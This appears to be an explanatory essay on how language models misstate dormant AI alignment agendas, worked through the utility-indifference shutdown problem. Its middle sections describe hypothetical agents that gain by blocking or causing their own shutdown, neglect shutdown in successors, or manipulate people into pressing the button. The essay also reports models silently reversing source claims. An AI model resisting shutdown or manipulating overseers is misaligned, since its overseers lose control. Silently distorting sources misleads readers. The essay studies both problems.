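# How Language Models Misreconstruct Neglected AI Alignment Research Agendas

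## What it means to reconstruct a research agenda faithfully

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Much of this work belongs to research agendas. An agenda is a line of work on a central problem, with reasons for its approach, some partial results and some known obstacles. Some agendas have gone dormant, meaning that few or no people now work on them, though their papers, forum posts and talks survive. A newcomer can ask a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, to write a new account of a dormant agenda's claims and reasons. That account, called a reconstruction, can read well but misstate the work.

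In an invented example, two researchers write a short note in 2013 about machines that plan. They argue that a machine that searches for the plan with the highest score will tend to pick plans that exploit mistakes in the scoring, and that it should instead stop at the first plan that scores well enough. They admit that they cannot say how much is enough. In 2026 a student asks a language model what the researchers argued. The model answers that they warned of "reward hacking", in which a system collects its training reward without doing the task, and that they recommended halting training early.

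The note was about how a finished machine chooses among plans, not about training. The answer would pass in a seminar, but a student who trusts it will look for the idea in the wrong literature. It also omits the admission about "enough", the only place where the note identified work still to do.

### What a reconstruction has to carry

A reconstruction has to include more than an agenda's conclusions, because someone who might resume the work needs the history behind them. A reader who only wants a finding can do without most of that history.

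A faithful reconstruction must state the problem as the authors did, because small changes in wording can turn it into a different problem. Philosophers interviewed for *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools* (2024) said that a reformulation that looks trivial to a layperson may shift the meaning for a specialist. The reconstruction must also give the authors' assumptions, including those about future machines, since they may have assumed a kind of machine that nobody went on to build. Finally, it must explain why they chose their approach over an obvious alternative, because otherwise the results look arbitrary.

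A faithful reconstruction should state each result with its conditions, so that a proof about a simplified machine is presented as a result about that machine. It should give failed attempts as much space as successes, because a newcomer who doesn't know that an approach has failed may spend a year on it. If two of the authors disagreed over whether a result counted as progress, the reconstruction should include their disagreement as part of the agenda, even if that makes the summary less tidy.

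### Faithful, plausible, charitable, true

People call a reconstruction "good" for at least four reasons. A faithful reconstruction matches what the authors claimed, why they claimed it and what they left open, including their gaps and errors. A plausible one convinces a reader who does not check the sources. A charitable one repairs or strengthens the authors' argument. A true one is right about the subject matter, whatever the authors thought.

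The 2013 note is enough to pull these apart.

| What the reconstruction tells the reader | Standard it meets | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The authors think it safer to stop at the first good-enough plan. They give no reason why that plan should be free of exploits, and they cannot define "enough". | Faithful | Not very plausible: the hole in the argument looks like the summariser's carelessness. The advice may also be false. |
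| The authors warned of reward hacking and recommended halting training early. | Plausible | Not faithful: the note was not about training. |
| Exploits produce extreme scores, so a machine that settles for a moderate score will mostly meet honest plans first. | Charitable | Not faithful: the authors never mentioned extreme scores. Not true wherever an exploit earns a moderate score. |
| Settling for "enough" helps only if exploits are rarer among the first good-enough plans than among the top scorers. | True | Not faithful, and not charitable either: it weakens the authors' conclusion. |

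Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, similarly define a faithful reconstruction of a single argument as one that preserves its content and intent without adding or distorting anything. Their experiments show that a reconstruction can pass a check of its logic and still differ from the author's argument.

Truth is the standard most easily mistaken for faithfulness, because correcting a source's error feels like a service to the reader. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models make such corrections without announcing them. They built 940 pairs of short documents. The documents in each pair share a template, but the central claim of one fits what models learn in training and that of the other contradicts it. The researchers had 22 models, some at intermediate stages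 of training, summarise the documents, and another model judged whether each summary kept the claim or at least openly flagged disagreement. When the prompt simply requested a summary, the rate of faithful summaries was lower for the contradicting documents than for the agreeing ones for every model, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Some summaries reported the opposite of the source without flagging the change.

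Here the model changed content that was in the source, whereas confabulation adds reasoning or detail that the source lacks. But the gap was close to zero on political, moral and unsettled scientific questions, so an old agenda's contested claims are probably at less risk of silent correction than claims the field now treats as refuted.

Model-written text can seem plausible even to experts. The review *From Text to Discovery* (2026) reports that trained experts could distinguish philosophical text by a model such as GPT-3 from the work of professionals such as Daniel Dennett more often than chance, but less reliably than anticipated. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and those readers were experts. A newcomer reading a current model's account of an agenda that nobody around them knows has much less to go on.

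### What Skinner and Rorty allow an interpreter to do

Historians of ideas debated these standards for human interpreters long before language models existed. In *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas*, Quentin Skinner (1969) described a habit he called the "mythology of coherence". Interpreters assume that a writer's thoughts form a closed system, which the writer may never have achieved or even wanted, and then explain away every contradiction as merely apparent. Skinner replies that an apparent contradiction may be a real one. John Locke, whom textbooks label a liberal, defended a markedly authoritarian position in his early works, so the label fits, at best, the views he held in his fifties. Skinner accepts that some writers did build systems, and suggests Thomas Hobbes as one, but interpreters may claim coherence only if they find it in the texts.

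He also criticizes looking for "anticipations" of later ideas in earlier writers. Scholars debated, for example, whether Marsilius of Padua, a medieval political writer, held a doctrine of the separation of powers, although the historical argument behind that doctrine appeared some two centuries after his death. The same reasoning applies to blame, because saying that a writer failed to do something presupposes that the writer was trying to do it. A reader who faults a 2013 agenda for "overlooking" language models has therefore mistaken their own interests for the authors'.

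Skinner's maxim sets the limit on faithful reconstruction. *Analytic Philosophy and History of Philosophy* (Beaney, 2013) quotes it as forbidding an interpreter to ascribe to anyone a meaning that the person "could never be brought to accept as a correct description". The planning note's imaginary writers could not accept "halt training early" as a correct description of their advice. Under the maxim, an interpreter may report contradictions, changes of mind and gaps, and explain them from the circumstances of the time, but may not fix them.

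The philosopher Richard Rorty (1984), in *The historiography of philosophy*, is more permissive. He distinguishes historical reconstruction, which obeys Skinner's maxim, from rational reconstruction, which treats dead philosophers as colleagues and restates their views in present-day terms to find out whether they were right. Rorty wants both, provided interpreters "do them separately". He objects to anachronism only when interpreters don't recognize it. In a passage that the blog post *Richard Rorty on the Historiography of Philosophy* (2014) reproduces, he notes that people naturally describe Columbus as discovering America, though Columbus thought he had reached Cathay.

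Rorty holds that historical reconstructions should converge, and that a newly found manuscript could confirm one. Rational reconstructions need not converge, because each school will re-educate Plato differently before arguing with him. So if two accounts conflict over what an agenda's authors claimed, at least one is wrong, but both may be right if they conflict only over the agenda's strongest version.

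Beaney finds Rorty inconsistent about whether an interpreter can keep the two jobs apart. Rorty also holds that nobody can work out what the dead meant without some view of how much they got right, so interpreters must go back and forth between meaning and truth. That seems a correct description of reading, since someone who knows nothing about planning machines will not understand the 2013 note. But the interpreter can still mark, in the finished account, which sentences report the authors' views and which improve on them.

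In his 1900 book on Leibniz, Bertrand Russell set out to reconstruct the system that Leibniz "should have written", and then found inconsistencies in it. The philosopher Ernst Cassirer objected, as Beaney recounts, that the conflicting views might come from different points in Leibniz's development or respond to different pressures. Similarly, if an agenda's authors revised their position over several years of posts, merging the posts into one statement can make them seem to contradict themselves.

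### How a language model arrives at its answer

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text, adjusting its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. As Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) describe in *State over Tokens*, the model answers a question by taking in the whole sequence so far, producing one token, appending it, and starting again from the longer sequence. Only this sequence carries information from one step to the next. The same loop produces both sentences that repeat a real paper and sentences that no paper ever contained, and they look alike on the page.

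A model's explanation of how it reached its reading can't replace checking the source text. Levy and colleagues review evidence that the reasoning a model writes out before its answer can be convincing without accurately reflecting the computation that produced the answer. That reasoning may still suggest which passages to check.

After the first stage, developers train the model further on examples of good answers and on ratings, in which people or other models mark one answer as better than another. A rater who has not read the source can reward only plausibility. Zahraei and colleagues measured their faithfulness gap across these stages in Tulu-3 70B, a model with published intermediate versions. The gap was 4.2 percentage points after training on example answers and 31.2 after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. On safety-related material, the share of summaries that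 silently reversed the source rose from 6.2% to 46.9%, while visible hedging barely changed. The researchers suspect that the rejected answers included faithful summaries of objectionable claims, but these figures don't establish that.

A user who asks a model about an agenda without supplying documents gets an answer based on what the model learned in training, and has no passage to compare with it. If the user pastes in the texts or a search tool fetches them, they become part of the model's input. The user can then check the answer against them, but supplying the texts does not guarantee a faithful answer: in the experiments of Zahraei and colleagues, the model was given the source every time. They also cite earlier work by Xie and others, who found that models answering questions favour what they learned in training over the text supplied to them.

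### Why dormant agendas are a hard case

*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) observes that experimental research, much of it on large language models, has come to dominate alignment. A model trained on the field's output has presumably seen far more of that work than of a theoretical programme with only a dozen papers, even where both use the same words.

Researchers often didn't write down their reasons, because a small group that meets every week has no need to record why it dropped an approach or which assumption everyone shared. The surviving paper is then missing an argument, and readers may not be able to tell from the paper alone whether the group had one, thought the point obvious, or never noticed the gap.

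Mistakes in reconstructing a dormant alignment agenda may also go uncorrected because no one is there to object. Objectors mattered in the case of Michael Dummett's 1973 book on the logician Gottlob Frege. Frege's project was to show that arithmetic reduces to logic, but Dummett presented him as the founder of the philosophy of language, in search of a theory of meaning, and gave the arithmetical project little space. The book did a great deal for Frege's reputation, but Dummett's planned second volume, on the mathematics, took eighteen years to appear. In the meantime, Beaney writes, a one-sided Frege was dominant. Hans Sluga and other scholars went back to the sources and attacked the omissions, and Dummett conceded some of the points. Frege had been dead since 1925, but he had a community of specialists who had access to the texts and a professional interest in the quarrel. A dormant alignment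 agenda may have neither specialists nor active authors. Its former researchers may be alive and reachable, which is an advantage over Frege, but they have moved on to other work and are unlikely to read every summary of what they once thought.

### What evidence there is

A search of preprints from June 2025 onwards found no study that directly measures how often language models misstate alignment agendas, dormant or active. The search did not cover the news or the forums where alignment researchers publish much of their informal work, so a small test may exist there.

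Measurements on similar tasks are the strongest substitute. They come with controlled comparisons, as in the paired documents of Zahraei and colleagues, but those documents average 264 words and focus on a single claim, while an agenda may span dozens of texts over several years. The experiments can establish that a kind of error occurs and what makes it more common, but their percentages do not apply to whole agendas.

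Scholars' testimony is weaker evidence but closer to the task. The philosophers in *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools* complained of vague answers and superficially convincing corrections that did not address the problem they had raised. These are impressions, from 2024 or before, of models that developers have since replaced. In the history of science, *Computational conceptual history of scientific concepts* (2026) warns that a model's output can subtly shift control over interpretation away from the scholar, even when the model only assists. It adds that nobody in that field has yet carried out large-scale case studies.

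Documented cases from alignment itself prove that an error happened, because a reader can compare the misreading with the original passage. They can't be used to estimate how often errors happen, since people record the striking errors and not the summaries that were fine. Invented examples such as the 2013 note only make an error easier to recognise and are not evidence about models.

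## Choosing the version and the texts, with the shutdown problem as an example

Before prompting a model, researchers have to decide exactly what it should reconstruct, because an agenda's name rarely identifies a single version. "Utility indifference" is an idea for building an AI agent that gains nothing by preventing or provoking its own shutdown. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a version in 2010. He and three researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) analysed another in 2014, and further versions appeared in 2017 and 2020. The formulas differ, so a criticism of one version may not apply to another. If a student asks a model to explain utility indifference without specifying a version, the model may well blend several.

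### Naming the version and collecting the texts

The student's notes should therefore begin with a name, a list of authors and a date. Several later researchers start from the version that Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) set out in *Corrigibility*, a ten-page workshop paper. Soares and colleagues call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. Citations may give the year as 2014 or 2015, because MIRI released the paper on 18 October 2014, in the blog post *New paper* (2014), and the workshop took place in January 2015. The post also places the work in "Friendly AI research", an older name for the field, so a search for "alignment" could miss it.

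The next step is to gather the drafts, forum posts, comment threads, retractions and later criticism related to that version. Comments can matter a good deal. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an article on an explanatory wiki, ends with an objection from a reader. The reader had understood that researchers study corrigibility because it should follow from a kind of intellectual humility that nobody can yet model, and thought that utility indifference treats only the symptoms. The 2015 paper gives the objection some support. It describes the ideal as a system that somehow understands that it may be flawed, and admits that the work is not close to formalising one. A summary based on the equations alone would leave out that goal.

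LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post, has part of the Arbital explanation almost word for word under the title *utility indifference*. The student shouldn't count this copy as confirmation, because it is the same source.

Press coverage can also mislead by overstating a result. Laurent Orseau and Armstrong showed that some learning programs do not learn to avoid interruption. One of them, a standard Q-learner, ignores interruptions because it rates each situation as if it will always take the best action from there. The result covers only programs that cannot modify themselves. According to Arbital, the media reported it as a general solution to the off-switch problem, which neither researcher seems to have claimed. A model trained on that coverage could repeat the mistake.

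The student should also write down what is missing. Soares and colleagues cite a forthcoming paper by Armstrong, "AI Motivated Value Selection", for a version that avoids one of the failures described below. A student who hasn't traced that paper can't say how the version avoids the failure. Soares and colleagues were writing in 2015, so their paper can't show whether they later gave up on the approach, or why. If no later text explains this, the student should write "unknown".

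### What the 2015 paper claims

Soares and colleagues want to combine two goals in one agent. The programmers supply a utility function, $U_N$, which scores outcomes for the agent's normal work. They also want an off-switch because $U_N$ may contain mistakes. A second utility function, $U_S$, rewards shutting down. In the model, the agent acts once, observes whether the programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and acts again. It always picks the action with the highest expected utility, the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities.

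The combined function has to meet at least five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause one.
4. It builds subagents and successors only insofar as they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise it maximises $U_N$.

The authors first reject two simpler approaches. The first is to leave the agent uncertain about its goals so that it learns them from people. If its task were to maximise people's internal satisfaction, such an agent might investigate which drugs satisfy them most, and still resist anyone who tried to switch it off. The second is to penalise deception and tampering. The agent would then have reason to search for forms of deception that the penalty's definition misses, and the authors think it wrong to build a machine that runs such a search, even if they expect the search to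 fail. They want an agent that never has an incentive to deceive or tamper, so they look at indifference.

The obvious way to combine the functions, using $U_N$ if nobody presses the button and $U_S$ if somebody does, can give the agent a reason to interfere with the button. Suppose, with invented numbers, that normal work is worth 10, shutting down is worth 1, and the programmers will press the button with probability 0.2. An agent that leaves the button alone has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2, while one that blocks it has 10. The agent would therefore accept a loss of up to 1.8 to block the button, which breaks requirement 2. If shutting down were worth 12 instead, leaving the button alone would be worth 10.4 and forcing a press would be worth 12. The agent would then try to bring about its own shutdown, perhaps by doing something harmful enough to make the programmers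 press the button.

Fixing the value of shutdown at 10 would balance the two cases, but the balance wouldn't last. If the agent won a lottery, normal operation would become worth more than 10 and the incentive to block the button would return. The correction has to change with the agent's prospects. So the authors leave $U_N$ alone when there is no press, and replace $U_S$ with $U_S + f$ when there is one, where

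$$f(a_1) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a_1] - E[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a_1].$$

Here $E$ stands for an expected value and $a_1$ for the agent's first action. The positive term pays the agent for the work it would have done without the press. The negative term removes whatever it expects to get from shutting down. If $p$ is the probability of a press after $a_1$, the agent's expected utility is

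$$(1-p)\,E[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a_1] + p\,\big(E[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a_1] + f(a_1)\big) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a_1].$$

The probability $p$ has dropped out. In the example, $f$ is 10 − 1 = 9, so a press yields 1 + 9 = 10, exactly as much as no press, and the agent will pay nothing to make a press more or less likely. (If blocking were perfect, "given a press" would describe an impossible event, so strictly the formula needs some small chance of a press.)

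The problem arises because $f$ depends on $a_1$. Soares and colleagues imagine a construction project on which the agent writes the software for heavy machinery. Suppose that making the machinery obey the button reduces the value of the agent's work from 10 to 9.9. If the agent does this, $U_S$ is 1 and $f$ is 8.9, so the agent expects 9.9 whether or not anyone presses the button. If it doesn't, pressing the button leaves the machinery running, so suppose $U_S$ falls to −100. Then $f$ rises to 110, and the agent expects 10 either way. It therefore gains 0.1 by not making the machinery obey the button. A worse accident wouldn't change this choice, because $f$ would rise by as much as $U_S$ fell.

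This breaks requirement 4, that successors obey the button too. *Corrigibility* proves the general result that the agent will not sacrifice any $U_N$, however little, to preserve its shutdown behaviour in the things it builds or in its own rewritten code. It traces the failure to a conflict with requirement 5, because an agent that behaves exactly like a $U_N$ maximiser until someone presses the button can't also sacrifice some $U_N$ to keep the button working. The paper argues that the fault is probably not easy to remove, since the compensation that causes it is central to the method. It also leaves open how much an agent should sacrifice. An agent that put protecting its shutdown behaviour above everything else might use valuable resources to check repeatedly that it could still shut down.

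A reconstruction that stopped there would omit another defect. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the coin is worth 5. The agent can also build a small arm that presses the button on tails. Given no press, the coin must have landed heads, so the formula values the arm at 10 and the agent builds it. That breaks requirement 3, since the agent causes its own shutdown whenever the coin lands tails. The paper suggests that some form of counterfactual reasoning, in place of conditional probabilities, might repair this, but calls the neglect of successors "trickier". It concludes that possibly no simple combination of this form meets all five requirements, and that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation.

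All these results concern a model with three time steps. The authors state twice that they don't expect anyone to attach such a button to a real machine, and they call it unrealistic to assume, as they do, that programmers can already specify $U_S$.

### Starting the ledger

A source ledger is a table that links each claim in a reconstruction to a passage, or marks it as inferred or new. The student should start it during the first reading, because finding the passages again later is tedious. Six of its rows might look like this.

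| Claim in the reconstruction | Passage | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The correction is expected normal utility given no press, minus expected shutdown utility given a press, both conditional on the first action. | Soares and colleagues, section 3, equation 13 | Stated |
| The agent will pay nothing to make its successors obey the button. | Section 4.1, Theorem 6 | Stated, with a proof for the three-step model |
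| If a press has probability 0.2 and the utilities are 10 and 1, the correction is 9. | None; the formula is in section 3 | New: an illustration |
| The agent gains by building an arm that presses the button on tails. | Section 4.2, equations 17 to 21 | Stated, but a later sentence in the section has heads as the unlucky result |
| Armstrong's own version avoids the failure with successors. | End of section 4.1, citing a forthcoming paper | Stated without proof; conflicts with Arbital on an earlier version |
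| The authors gave up utility indifference because of the failure with successors. | None found | Inferred: omit it, or label it a guess |

The row about the coin records a slip in the paper. Heads pays 10 in the example, so it is the lucky result, but the later sentence treats it as unlucky. A model might correct the slip without saying so, or repeat it and invent a reason why heads should be unlucky. The ledger lists the original wording and the correction separately.

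Armstrong's row in the ledger shows why entries need dates. Soares and colleagues credit him with a version that avoids the failure with successors, though its agents act as if they held incorrect beliefs and so take bad gambles. According to Arbital, his original proposal has that failure. It added an offset $\theta$, the best expected utility available under the normal goal minus the best available under the shutdown goal. Since shutdown utility is subtracted, anything that ruins shutdown raises the offset. An agent that allows for future values of $\theta$ therefore loses nothing by ruining shutdown. Both accounts can be right if Armstrong changed his method in between, and the forthcoming paper should settle whether he did. But a reader who lists both as "Armstrong's utility indifference" will see an apparent contradiction. The ledger also needs a note on symbols, because Arbital writes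 $U_X$ and $U_Y$ where Soares and colleagues write $U_N$ and $U_S$.

### How dormant the approach is

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is a quick place to check whether anyone still works on an agenda. It collects about 800 links under some 70 agendas for the year to 30 November 2025. Two entries cover corrigibility, and the reviewers estimate that each has the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers. None of the 19 outputs in those entries has utility indifference in its title, and the approach isn't in the review's "graveyard" of inactive agendas either.

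That absence is weak evidence, as the reviewers warn. They spent about two hours on each entry and are not specialists in most of the topics. They tried to include early, hard-to-read work, but admit that they mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", meaning work that someone could already write a paper about. An unfinished proof, or an argument that persuaded a small team to stop work, is unlikely to be included. They also think their coverage of technical criticism is probably poor.

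The 2015 construction looks dormant, but people are still working on the shutdown problem. In 2019 Koen Holtman designed an agent and proved that, under stated conditions, it meets six requirements, five of them from the 2015 paper. Elliott Thornley proved theorems that build on those of Soares and colleagues, and Arb Research lists him as active in 2025. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein 2024) proposes agents that aim to be shut down. Soares and colleagues had warned that such an agent might manipulate people into pressing the shutdown button, and Goldstein replies that this problem is not so serious.

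*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (CAST; Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes an AI system whose one overriding objective is to give designated people the power to guide, correct and control it. This drops requirement 5, that the agent otherwise pursue the programmers' ordinary goal. The proposal is itself unsettled. Arb Research's list includes a post by Max Harms himself called *Serious Flaws in CAST*, and according to Wilbin, who interviewed Harms in October 2025, essentially no empirical work had followed the proposal. Successors like this one belong in the student's collection, but in a separate part of the ledger, because a model may otherwise attribute an answer from 2025 to authors who had found no solution in 2015.

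The Shallow Review is useful for finding people and texts, but a reconstruction shouldn't use it as a source for claims. The reviewers used language models one simple task at a time to extract details about papers, sort them and do some formatting. They checked the results, then asked ten friends and fifty technical researchers to look at the draft. But a commenter from AE Studio, the company behind the work in an entry called "Neglected Approaches", reported that all three titles listed there were invented. The links led to real work with different titles, so anyone who opened them would have noticed the problem within minutes. The entry also listed a critique, "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage", that didn't seem to exist. The commenter blamed a language model. Arb Research maintains that its staff wrote the review entirely themselves, but the web address listed for the critique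 contained the words "example-critique", so the critique was most likely a machine-made placeholder.

### Memory, retrieved passages or complete texts

A student can ask the model to answer from memory, have software fetch relevant passages, or give the model the full texts. No known experiment compares these methods on an alignment agenda, so the student has to choose based on how each one works and on evidence from other tasks.

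The model's memory alone is the weakest basis for a reconstruction. From memory, the model can't fill in the ledger's middle column, and any section numbers it gives need checking. It may also merge Armstrong's offset with the 2015 correction, since both have the same name. It can still suggest authors, older terms and possible titles for the student to look up.

Retrieval makes the sources visible, but only in pieces. A typical example is the AI Safety Chatbot, an early prototype that answers questions using a collection of alignment books, papers and posts. Its developers cut each text into chunks of a fixed size and store them in a database. When a user asks a question, the software finds the chunks closest to it in meaning and adds them to the prompt, with instructions on how to cite them. The model then writes an answer with links to the originals. The developers warn that the answers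 may be wrong despite the references.

The 2015 paper shows how that can happen without any malfunction. After proving that the corrected agent won't pay to change the probability of a press, the authors write that their function avoids all "manipulative actions" of the form they had discussed. The next sentence warns that this may seem to satisfy requirements 2 and 3, but does not. They give the reason, the arm that presses the button on tails, more than a page later. If a chunk ends between those two sentences, the model receives a true statement without the warning. It can then report that utility indifference removes the incentive to manipulate the button, and cite the correct paper for a conclusion its authors reject. A question such as "How does utility indifference work?" makes this more likely, because its wording is closer to the derivation than to the list of failures.

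Retrieval is still the better tool for finding a forgotten post among thousands. Once it has found one, the student should open the whole text. A ten-page paper fits easily into a current model's input, which keeps the claims together with their qualifications. For an agenda with dozens of texts, it seems safer to read them one at a time in date order and fill in the ledger after each, so that a later position doesn't end up in the account of an earlier one. The student also has to check that the equations were converted correctly from PDF to plain text. If the minus sign in $f$ is lost, the rest of the paper no longer makes sense, but a model may still try to interpret it.

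Complete texts prevent errors caused by missing context, but they don't prevent the silent corrections that Zahraei and colleagues measured. The student therefore still has to compare the answer with the passages.

### Summaries of summaries

Giving the model the original texts is safer than giving it an existing summary, which another model may have written, because repeated processing by models can distort a text. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested this effect. They took 150 short documents from each of three collections, had a model translate each one from English into another language and back, and repeated the cycle 100 times. Another model compared the facts in the results with the original. One news item, translated to and from Thai, began with a lorry driver fined because his load of slabs had fallen off and wrecked a passing car. After ten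 rounds, the item described a bus being fined instead of the driver. After fifty, it described the bus receiving compensation and included an explosion that was not in the original.

News articles lost facts roughly five times as fast, on average, when translated through Thai as through French, though the margins of error were wide. When the researchers had two models take turns, the text translated through French deteriorated slightly faster than it did with either model alone. Stricter prompts and less randomness in the model's choice of words reduced the distortion but did not eliminate it.

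These models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the experiment passed text through Thai a hundred times, so the rates don't apply to a current model that condenses a paper once or twice. But the same problem arises when each summary is written only from the previous one: if a fact or a condition disappears, later rounds have no source from which to restore it. The remedy is to write every new account from the original texts, using the ledger to find the relevant passages, and to use older summaries only to find things the student might have missed.

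Omitting a single condition from utility indifference can reverse the result. A summariser might reasonably shorten the correction to "normal utility minus shutdown utility" and drop the words "conditional on the agent's first action". The next reader, human or machine, may then take $f$ for a fixed 9. An agent that skips the safety software would then expect 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−100 + 9) = −10.2, and one that pays for it would expect 0.8 × 9.9 + 0.2 × (1 + 9) = 9.92. The agent would therefore pay for the software, and the failure that Soares and colleagues considered hardest to fix would not appear.

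## Reasoning the model invents to fill gaps

Even a model that has been given the original texts can't find a reason in them that nobody wrote down. The imaginary 2013 planning note recommends that a machine stop at the first good-enough plan, but doesn't explain why that plan should be free of exploits. A student who asks a model for the explanation will probably get one anyway. This is confabulation, in which the model presents its own reasoning as part of the original.

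### How a gap gets filled

The student pastes in the note and asks why its authors thought a good-enough plan would be safer. The model begins, "The researchers argued that", and many continuations fit. To use invented numbers, it might have a 40% chance of writing that exploits produce extreme scores, a 25% chance of writing that a machine which stops early has less time to find exploits, and a 2% chance of writing that the note gives no reason. The last is unlikely because the model learned from people's writing, and people who begin an explanation that way usually have a reason to give.

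If the model writes the sentence about extreme scores, everything it writes next depends on that sentence just as it depends on the note. The model may add that extreme scores are rare among the first few plans, and that this is why the researchers cared about stopping early. Each addition fits the one before, so the answer becomes more coherent as it gets longer, but the note supports none of the additions. They have the same tone as the sentences that do restate the note, and the student never sees the 40%.

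Alignment researcher Abram Demski gave an early account of this behaviour in 2024. When he asked Claude or GPT-4 for papers on a very niche topic, they usually made the references up, and he often couldn't tell until he searched for them. Demski suggested thinking of a language model as a good prior (the probabilities someone holds before seeing the evidence) over what humans might say. On that view, an invented reference is fairly good performance, rather than the malfunction people tend to call it, because it resembles what a person might have cited. The remedy is to supply the missing information, and Demski wanted tools that would let researchers correct a specific output and have the correction persist.

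His remarks are dated. He was describing his own experience, mostly with versions of Claude older than Claude 3, and had no systematic experiments to report. Assistants can now search for a paper before citing it, but a search can't find a reason that nobody recorded, so his account still fits the planning note.

### Why training rewards a guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain such errors statistically. They start with a model that has completed only the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text, and ask how well it could sort valid statements from errors. Half the items in this sorting test are valid statements from the training text, and half are random errors. Any language model can take the test: an item counts as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above a threshold, one divided by the number of possible errors.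 The paper proves that

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

Here err is the share of the model's outputs that are errors, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ ("is it valid") is the share of test items the model misclassifies. $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. $\delta$ measures miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their frequency in real text. Training tends to keep $\delta$ small, because a model with a large $\delta$ could predict better by scaling those probabilities up or down. So a model that can't tell true statements of some kind from false ones will produce false ones.

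Birthdays are a good example because nobody can work one out from other facts about a person. For facts like these, the error rate is at least roughly the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question comes up exactly once. This follows from Alan Turing's use of the share of observations that occur once to estimate the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur once, about 20% of further birthday questions will concern people the model has never read about, and it can only guess at those. The model may well know the birthdays it saw once, but their number indicates how many others it has missed.

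With $\text{sr}$ for the singleton rate, $N$ for the number of training examples and $|E_c|$ for the number of wrong answers to a question $c$, the theorem states that, with probability at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates per person, 100 million examples and perfect calibration, this guarantees an error rate of about 18%. In controlled simulations, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) found that hallucination rose roughly in line with the share of facts seen once. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, reduced hallucination, in some cases by half. It also made the model less well calibrated, as the theory would predict.

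A model can avoid all these errors by answering "I don't know". For this reason, *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of a paper by Kalai and colleagues, says that hallucinations are not inevitable. The researchers think models seldom give this answer because of how developers test them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a better expected score. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave a different wrong date each time.

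### From facts to reasons

The theorem about birthdays doesn't apply directly to reasons, because it assumes that every candidate answer is equally likely to be right. That assumption suits birthdays, but someone who knows alignment has much better than a 1 in 365 chance of guessing why a team dropped a method. *Innovation* (2026) discusses a related assumption in Kalai and Santosh Vempala's earlier theorem from 2024. In that theorem, every statement missing from the training data has the same chance of being true or, in a weaker version, a chance within a fixed factor of the average.

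In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the *Nature* version of the argument, Kalai and colleagues link unavoidable errors to one-off details and exempt recurring regularities such as grammar. Researchers often drop methods for similar kinds of reasons, and a model can learn these patterns. But the reason that persuaded a particular team in 2013 is a one-off detail, and if nobody wrote it down, it never appears in the training data.

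The guarantee also requires very many examples. If $N$ were the dozen papers of a small agenda, the square-root term would exceed 14. Since an error rate can't exceed 1, the theorem would guarantee nothing.

An invented reason doesn't always fit their definition of a hallucination as a plausible falsehood, because it may be a good argument that the researchers never made. Without a record of the real reason, nobody can score the guess. The model draws on sensible patterns, so its wrong reasons are probably harder to spot than its wrong dates.

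The argument about scoring carries over better because it depends only on how graders treat an admission of ignorance. Kalai and colleagues point out that it also holds for models with search tools, which still gain by guessing when a search finds nothing. Language models used as graders may sometimes mark a bluff as correct. That risk seems greater for an explanation than for a date, because a grader can find an explanation convincing without consulting the source.

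### A glossary that LessWrong tested in public

In November 2024 LessWrong tested machine-written definitions of jargon in its posts. Whenever an author with at least 100 karma, the site's measure of reputation, saved a draft, Claude picked out terms that readers might not know, drafted an explanation of each and guessed which ones were worth including. According to *JargonBot Beta Test*, the post announcing the feature, by default readers saw only the explanations that the author had approved, labelled to show whether a machine or a person had written them. Readers could switch on the others, with a warning that this was "AI slop" the author didn't necessarily endorse.

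The announcement used the opening of Vanessa Kosoy's post on infra-Bayesian physicalism to demonstrate the glossary. Infra-Bayesianism is her account of how an agent should reason when none of the hypotheses it can handle describes the world exactly. The physicalist version also drops the assumption of a sharp boundary between the agent and the world. LessWrong's developer enabled the demonstration before checking the initial definition with Kosoy, and admitted this in a footnote that ended "It might be wrong!" In the announcement, the developer also worried that an AI might get things subtly wrong on a site at the centre of alignment discussion without anyone noticing.

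A reader soon complained about the glossary entry for "ultracontribution", a term that doesn't occur in the demonstrated passage. The entry defined it as "a mathematical object representing uncertainty over probability", which the reader said describes what the object is supposed to be, but not what it is.

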